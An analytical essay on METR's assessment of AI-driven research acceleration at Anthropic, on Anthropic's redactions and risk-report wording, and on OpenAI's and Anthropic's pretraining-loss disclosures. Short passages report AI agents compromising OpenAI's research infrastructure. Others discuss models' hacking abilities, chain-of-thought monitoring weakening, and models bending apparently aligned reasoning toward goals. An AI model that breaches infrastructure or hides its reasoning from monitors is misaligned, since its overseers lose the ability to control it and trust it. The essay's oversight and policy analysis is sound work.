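Anthropic said that most of the redactions in its Opus 4.6 report protected intellectual property. In November 2026 it gave a different reason, acceleration, for removing evidence from a METR safety study. METR had been measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Dario Amodei had named this speedup as his first concern in September, when he called on the industry to slow down.

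### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, which they used mostly for data analysis.

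METR called the access "unprecedented". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what Anthropic offered besides the interviews:

- metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning
- the computing power used for training in each domain
- benchmark scores for internal models
- analyses of how much AI speeds up the work
- forecasts of a future model's metrics

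The team also examined data on headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

One useful record was the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Someone who tracks only product launches can miss a model already being used to build its successor.

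METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text without METR's agreement. METR could tell readers that information had been removed and whether the removal mattered. Because the assessment was METR's own publication, SB 53's list of permitted reasons for redaction didn't apply, and Anthropic could remove information on the grounds that it might accelerate AI progress.

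METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check during the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic defends publishing alignment methods by saying that it wants to speed up safety more than capabilities. The share of computing power that goes to safety is one of the few numbers that could show whether the company acts on this.

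METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How AECI works

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the original index as combining many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time.

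A single scale is useful because it allows comparisons between models that were tested on partly different benchmarks. Developers move to harder benchmarks once the best models get nearly everything right, because a better model can't score much higher on the old ones. The index treats each model as having one level of ability and each benchmark as having a level of difficulty, and uses the values that best fit all the scores.

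METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's AECI scores were rising, so it compared the slope of the line before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

If scores had risen by 10 points a year and then began rising by 19, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9.

The scale's weakness is that nobody can say for certain that going from 150 to 160 is as much progress as going from 140 to 150. Recent progress looks faster than it was if the scale overstates the distance between hard tasks, and slower if it understates it.

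### What METR found

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

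| Measure | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Most of the METR team supported it. Because the judgement also rests on evidence besides AECI, some of it not public, METR could settle on "about two" when the index alone would allow almost no acceleration.

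METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so its own scores may be a better guide to real ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so gets inflated scores. There isn't enough public data to tell which explanation is right.

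Including the unreleased models' scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The internal scores make that argument much harder. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this evidence even though it shows rivals that the company has stronger models than the ones it sells.

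METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the increase by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It called this share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

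AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly measured how much AI helps people do research, not a system that improves itself.

### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji to estimate how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about twelvefold, which METR considered very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how that estimate could be true even if the rate of progress only doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

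Her argument goes from the overall rate back to the researchers:

1. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose that $g_M$ is the old rate of progress from methods and $g_C$ is the rate from compute. For total progress to double, progress from methods has to speed up by a factor of
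$$\frac{2(g_M+g_C)-g_C}{g_M} = 2+\frac{g_C}{g_M}$$
This is 2.5 if compute used to contribute half as much as methods, and 3 if it contributed the same. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because neither the size of the speed-up nor AI's share of it is certain.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
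3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To sustain the new pace for several months, AI has to help more and more. This brings Cotra to a factor of about 10.

Ten is close to the poll's 12, but the agreement is limited evidence because an emoji vote is a poor measurement and Cotra says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. Still, her calculation shows that the poll and METR's estimate don't contradict each other.

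Cotra had to assume how much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods. METR saw estimates of this but had to redact them, so outsiders can't use them.

### What Anthropic removed

METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide, but METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

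The withheld evidence bears on each of the main questions in the assessment:

| Question | What readers can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | AECI results, including internal models | Key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the increase comes from AI? | METR's estimate of 80%, staff remarks, informal polls | Some of the evidence that METR used to choose between explanations |
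| Will progress keep accelerating? | METR's view that no obvious bottleneck would prevent it over the next year | Details of bottlenecks, forecasts for future models |

The assessment also has no figures for individual stages of training, so readers can't tell whether AI helps more with pretraining or with reinforcement learning.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This plausibly describes much of the missing material. A rival could use a list of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research to decide which problems to work on first, and intermediate measures might show which changes in training had worked. Such information could help a rival speed up its own research, as well as reveal how fast Anthropic is progressing.

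The case for removing the forecasts and the estimates of algorithmic progress is less clear. No one could learn a method from an estimate of algorithmic progress alone. It could still lead a rival to spend more on research, but so could the headline finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, which Anthropic let METR publish. If the company had mainly feared that news of its progress would make rivals hurry, it would have had the most reason to withhold that finding. Its decisions fit better with a fear that rivals would copy its methods or plans.

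A company protecting its market position would also worry about helping other labs go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, gave both commercial and acceleration reasons for the redactions when he responded to the assessment on X. According to Brinsa, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation that METR printed includes only the acceleration reason, so anyone who read only that would have an incomplete account of Anthropic's motives.

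METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redactions are a bigger problem than they would be if the evidence were clear, because readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it means as well as its honesty in reporting it, and other experts can't offer a different interpretation.

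Readers have some grounds for that trust. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it seems to have changed its mind because of what it saw. METR also listed ways it could be wrong. The true figure would be higher if Anthropic were closer to automating its research than METR thought, and lower if the period before October 2025 had been unusually slow or if other factors mattered more than AI. But readers can't use this list to correct the estimate, because the evidence needed to weigh most of the items is missing.

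### The public and private versions of the August risk report

METR also reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August, two days after METR's staff arrived. The report covers February to July 2026 and is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low.

In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (models were scoring too high for the tests to measure further improvement).

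The private version, which METR also received, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

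The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but most people who read "not yet" would think the company was some distance from the threshold, and wouldn't guess that one of its indicators was 1.97.

Concern about advancing AI capabilities doesn't explain this difference. A rival that had been told Anthropic's speed-up was significant but below a factor of two would gain almost nothing from learning that it was about two, and couldn't use the correction to train a better model. The other figures in the private version may have been sensitive, but Anthropic could have withheld those and still written that a factor of two was plausible.

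Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for how much it had revealed in the August report, including some alarming information that it had no obligation to disclose, but only on the condition that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". The possibility of having passed two may not be the worst thing in the private version, but readers of the public version would have wanted to know about it.

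### Why a factor of two matters

Anthropic's own policy gives the number its importance. In the version that took effect in July, as Cotra summarizes it, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" means two things:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research.
- AI automating research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

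Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an external review of any significantly redacted risk report on it. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 therefore affects whether outsiders must examine what the company removed. Anthropic invited METR without being required to, but a voluntary review is easier to narrow or cancel than a required one.

METR could accept that Anthropic's July models posed little risk and still think they had plausibly crossed the threshold, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger. METR (2026) had made a related objection in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

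Cotra goes further and thinks, based on the public assessment and the policy, that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That is a stronger warning than "not yet", and it came less than three months after the August report. Companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose risks, which may explain some of the change. Anthropic's research may also have sped up in the meantime.

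Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, the policy's baseline is higher than METR's, and the true ratio of recent progress to the baseline is lower. The true ratio is higher if AI was already helping during the months METR averaged, because progress without it would have been slower.

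The statement in the August report used yet another comparison, between Anthropic's research with AI and the same research without it. METR's October estimates show how much this can matter. If progress has doubled, from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In that case, METR could correctly say that the pace had doubled, and Anthropic could correctly say that AI hadn't doubled it.

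Outsiders would need evidence that Anthropic has kept secret to tell whether the conditions in its policy were met. The policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, and its forecasts are among the things METR couldn't describe. The second condition depends on how much of the increase comes from AI, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for its view on this are also redacted.

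### Reactions to the redactions

METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This is a mild complaint from an organization that had lost most of its best evidence. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it was probably being polite.

McCandlish agreed with much of METR's conclusions. In his post, which the Associated Press reported, he wrote that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. His agreement is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the private evidence, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the redactions went too far, since he works for the company that made them.

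Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the assessment couldn't have happened otherwise. This seems right, if incomplete. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might have refused to let METR see its training metrics, and the public would know less than it does now. The assessment also changed people's minds. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the limits on METR's access but still calls the central finding significant.

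Only Anthropic could decide how much to redact, which makes it hard to treat redaction as a trade. METR learned what Anthropic would remove only after it had done the work, when its main choice was between publishing a thin account and publishing nothing. Anthropic could also remove evidence that a rival couldn't use. METR could have told readers that such a redaction affected its findings, but it couldn't have shown them the evidence.

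Brinsa is more worried about timing. He argues that if each model helps build the next, oversight has to happen in the months between an internal advance and its public disclosure. A redaction that would be harmless in a slower field could then last until after the decisions it affects have been made. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said when it will release the evidence it removed from METR's assessment, though it published some figures on pretraining loss a month later.

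Mowshowitz also wants Congress to see the full assessment and whatever else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the evidence. Unlike publication, this would test whether Anthropic is withholding the evidence only to avoid speeding up its rivals. Members of Congress don't train AI models, so if that is its only worry, Anthropic should have little objection to showing them the evidence in confidence. It could reasonably worry about leaks, and a committee would need staff who understand training metrics. But Anthropic has already shown this material to METR, another outside organization, and many of the people who would have to respond to a dramatic acceleration in AI research work in government.

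## The training-progress data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun publishing some data on their training progress when Anthropic removed measures of its own progress from METR's assessment in November 2026. They started in September with measurements of how much AI contributes to their research, and by early December both had released figures on pretraining loss. Both gave safety as the reason for publishing, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had cited it as a reason for saying less about GPT-4.

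### How much research the agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, and the top 10% of users each used more than $7,000 worth.

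OpenAI also published less impressive figures. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI warned that research as a whole was probably not speeding up as much as these measures. For example, an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full workday to the total.

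Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called OpenAI's account "unusually granular". It included details of OpenAI's own attempt to slow down. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2%. But the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI could easily have left out that the restriction mostly shifted computing power to other work, which anyone designing a slowdown needs to know.

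OpenAI said it wanted to inform the public, encourage other labs to disclose similar data and help the field agree on measurement standards. It also thinks governments should require labs to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. But it reserved the right to protect "security and proprietary information", so it could still withhold data for competitive reasons. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, on 18 November, added measures of how researchers spend their time, how the use of agents compares with labour costs, and how OpenAI's models score on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

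Anthropic followed on 17 September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a lab allocates its computing power. Anthropic gave a snapshot of its own figures and, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explained its methods so that other labs could use them. It called for doing "everything possible" to bring the public's knowledge closer to that of the labs.

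Seven weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The November redactions are consistent with the September statement only if "everything possible" excludes whatever might help a rival. Anthropic had recommended computing power as one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify and had said that outside evaluators would monitor metrics like these. Yet during METR's study, Anthropic dropped the planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The snapshot may show part of that division, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

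### What pretraining loss measures

The September figures mostly describe how people work. Pretraining loss describes the models themselves, at the stage before reinforcement learning turns them into assistants.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. To measure its loss, engineers give it text that it hasn't trained on and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

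$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.84. If a better model gives the third token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the loss falls to 0.61. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

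Perplexity is $e^L$, or about 2.3 for the first model. That model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published *log-perplexity*, which is another name for the loss. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms, which would make its unit the *nat* per token. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI had plotted loss in bits per word, using logarithms to base 2. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives GPT-4o's loss as about 0.904, which is a perplexity of about 2.5 if the unit is nats and 1.9 if it is bits. The unit doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same chart.

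### OpenAI's figures and its proposal for shared limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's loss figures for models from GPT-3.5, which launched in 2022, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures include an internal model that the company hadn't released.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. OpenAI's products improved enormously over that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from later training and the move to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, dropped a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra, and was lower still for the internal model.

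A rival can tell from the chart roughly when OpenAI's pretraining stalled and recovered, and that a better model exists, but not how OpenAI brought the loss down. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warned in 2023 that news of a coming model could lead competitors to rush, and the chart's data point for an unreleased model is such news.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but said that this concern was "outweighed by the urgency" of establishing shared safety measures. In the GPT-4 report, by contrast, OpenAI had cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold information.

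He wanted labs to use loss to pace their development. According to Kaplan's summary of the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each lab could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Loss is also relevant to monitoring. In his September essay, Pachocki listed better pretraining among the reasons why reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Models with better pretraining can do more without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. He also thought that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If he is right, a steep fall in loss is a sign that models are gaining abilities that OpenAI can't observe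 with one of its main safety tools. This is a more specific safety reason for publishing loss data than a general wish to inform the public.

The disclosure also benefited OpenAI. The recent part of the chart is flattering, and the company drew praise from safety researchers, which is rare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. Cotra was glad OpenAI had published the data and hoped others would do the same. But a company interested only in publicity could have started the chart in 2026 and left out the three flat years.

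### Seven times faster

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, leaving out the internal model:

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Fall in perplexity per year, if the unit is nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2% |
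| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 14% |

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. The difference of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 equals more than a year of progress at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because loss hardly moved in the earlier period, when reinforcement learning supplied most of the progress. It doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Nor does it conflict with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which was for a different company and used a measure of finished models. The loss data adds evidence that pretraining contributed to OpenAI's recent progress, which outsiders had no good way to know before.

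One of several doubts about the measurement concerns the *tokenizer*, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that it may not have corrected for the change. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a file into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total of 90. If the new one cuts the same file into 90 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.0. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart may understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. The change can't explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

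The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. Training on more code should lower a model's loss on code, even if the model improves less at predicting other text. According to Raschka, labs do adjust the share of code in their training data. OpenAI also acknowledged that the sample was small. Testing every model on the same text makes comparisons between them fairer, but a small sample may not represent other kinds of writing, or even other code. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible.

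OpenAI could resolve most of these doubts without explaining how it trains its models. It could report the loss per character instead of per token, and repeat the test on a larger and more varied set of texts.

### Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also included unreleased models. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, noted that labs rarely share such data, and said he was "responding in kind".

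In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds had seen no compelling safety argument for publishing details of pretraining. Kaplan now gave one: labs need shared measures to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight. Loss is useful for this because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

**Loss leaves out reinforcement learning.** The examples that oaoage takes from Kaplan's post compare loss with AECI:

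| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models differ by 10 points but have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If labs had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

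In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that at a fixed perplexity, the capabilities of open-weight reasoning models still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or mixed data. If it also holds for the leading labs, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure of this, particularly because labs under such a limit would put more effort into everything else.

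**Labs could game the limit.** A lab can change its measured loss by changing how it organizes training or formats the test. For example, it could move some of its code from pretraining to a later stage. The loss on code would then be higher when measured, although the finished model might be just as good. A limit would give labs a reason to do this, which would make loss a worse measure.

**A limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than letting pretraining improve. OpenAI's September figures make the shift seem likely, since its researchers quickly found other uses for the computing power when the company restricted Astra. Pachocki also gave a reason to worry about the result in his essay, where he wrote that a model trained enough on very hard goals can learn to bend apparently aligned thoughts to whatever achieves the goal.

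But better pretraining is also risky, because it lets models do more without visible reasoning, while reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI describes at least leaves a chain of thought to read. Whether Kaplan's third objection succeeds therefore depends on whether the additional reinforcement learning would make models worse faster than the limit preserved our ability to monitor them. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this.

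Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raised the further difficulty that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A lab can forecast its next model's loss quite accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do, so it is hard to say in advance where a limit should go.

The companies disagree less than the three objections suggest. Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Each company might prefer a limit that would bind its rival first. Outsiders can't tell which company a limit on loss would favour, because the published figures aren't comparable.

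### What OpenAI and Anthropic still withhold

Each company measured loss on its own code. Kaplan says that readers can therefore compare only the slopes of the two curves, not the values. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because some code is more predictable and leaves less room for improvement.

Neither company appears to have published:

- the data it trained the models on
- the methods that lowered the loss
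- the size of each model
- the exact amount of computing power behind each point on its curve
- results on a test that both companies have taken

Raschka would have liked to see OpenAI's chart with computing power on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would have shown how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's computing power secret in 2023.

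Most of the list is what a lab would withhold if it wanted to show how fast it was advancing without showing others how to do the same. The lack of a common test is harder to explain this way, because nobody can copy a method from a loss score on a neutral set of texts, and labs would need comparable scores to know whether they were all respecting the same limit. But comparable scores would also show who is ahead, so a company worried about competition would have good reason to avoid them. It may also be too early for a common test, since agreeing on one takes time and OpenAI's proposal was less than two weeks old when Anthropic replied. Mowshowitz thinks labs can start with figures that aren't comparable, because the most useful information at first is how each lab's own models progress over time.

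Google doesn't appear to have released a loss curve or anything close to it.

### How much the curves give away

Anthropic had said that it was redacting METR's assessment to avoid accelerating other developers. A comment by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on the forum LessWrong, suggests that loss curves could also accelerate them somewhat. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he inferred from the two companies' charts that both were probably continuing to pretrain older models instead of always starting from scratch. He also thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had benefited from new methods, which he guessed were equivalent to using about three times as much computing power.

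Nesov may be wrong, and he had other information too. But specialists at a rival lab know much more than he does about which methods are promising, so they could probably infer more. Publishing a loss curve therefore carries some risk, even though the curve doesn't show how the model was trained.

It is unknown whether Anthropic's loss figures were among the evidence it had removed from METR's assessment 29 days earlier. Anthropic had offered METR metrics from pretraining, and METR listed key intermediate measures among the things it couldn't describe. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted assessment contained equivalent perplexity scores, because they would be such a natural thing to look at, but he said he had no private information.

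If Calvin is right, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too helpful to other developers in November. OpenAI's disclosure could explain the change. Once OpenAI had shown that pretraining was improving quickly again, a second curve showing the same thing would do less to speed up other developers. It would also do Anthropic less commercial harm, because Anthropic was no longer the only company revealing its position. Both reasons for withholding the data became weaker on the same day, so we can't tell from the timing which had mattered more.

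If Calvin is wrong, the redacted material was probably more detailed or more useful, and there is no inconsistency. Anthropic could settle this without revealing anything new by saying whether METR had seen the curve and whether Anthropic had asked METR to leave it out.

The loss curve in the December post is also related to the estimate of effective compute that Anthropic redacted from its 2025 pilot report, because a lower loss is one sign of more effective compute. Readers would need to know how Anthropic's loss falls with computing power to convert one into the other. Even so, the company had become willing to show its progress from one model to the next.

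### The compute figure and plans to monitor large computers

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability.

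This number may be more useful to other developers than the loss curve. A lab that believed it needed several times as many chips to compete now knows it could get much further with the ones it has, if it finds better methods. If avoiding acceleration were Anthropic's overriding concern, it would have had good reason to keep the number private. But governments had been relying on the same inflated estimates, and they need accurate ones to design rules.

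Many proposals for controlling AI depend on monitoring large computers, because chips are easier to find and count than ideas. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If developers get 40% of that speed in practice, 25,000 chips need about four months to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Inspectors could probably find a site that large. If better methods cut the requirement to a third, 8,000 chips could finish in about the same time, and the project would be easier to hide.

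backslashN therefore called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One such proposal, called Plan A, would have labs publish their algorithmic advances. Its reasoning was that this would be safe as long as inspectors monitored every computer powerful enough to use them. If dangerous models need less computing power than the plan assumed, unmonitored computers could use the published methods sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers had hoped.

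Nesov thought the news was less serious. Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, but he pointed out that the strongest ones, in the Mythos and Fable series, may have needed more than $10^{26}$ operations. If the first Fable model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need $10^{26}$ to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. How well monitoring works depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require, which Anthropic's figure doesn't show.

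A fixed legal threshold, such as the $10^{26}$ operations in California's SB 53, has a similar weakness. The law would not cover a developer that kept every model below that figure, however capable those models were.

If monitoring computers becomes less effective, labs also have a stronger safety reason to keep their training methods secret, because more people could use those methods without permission or rare equipment. Kaplan's figure therefore supports withholding the methods behind it, and governments can consider that argument only because Anthropic published the figure.
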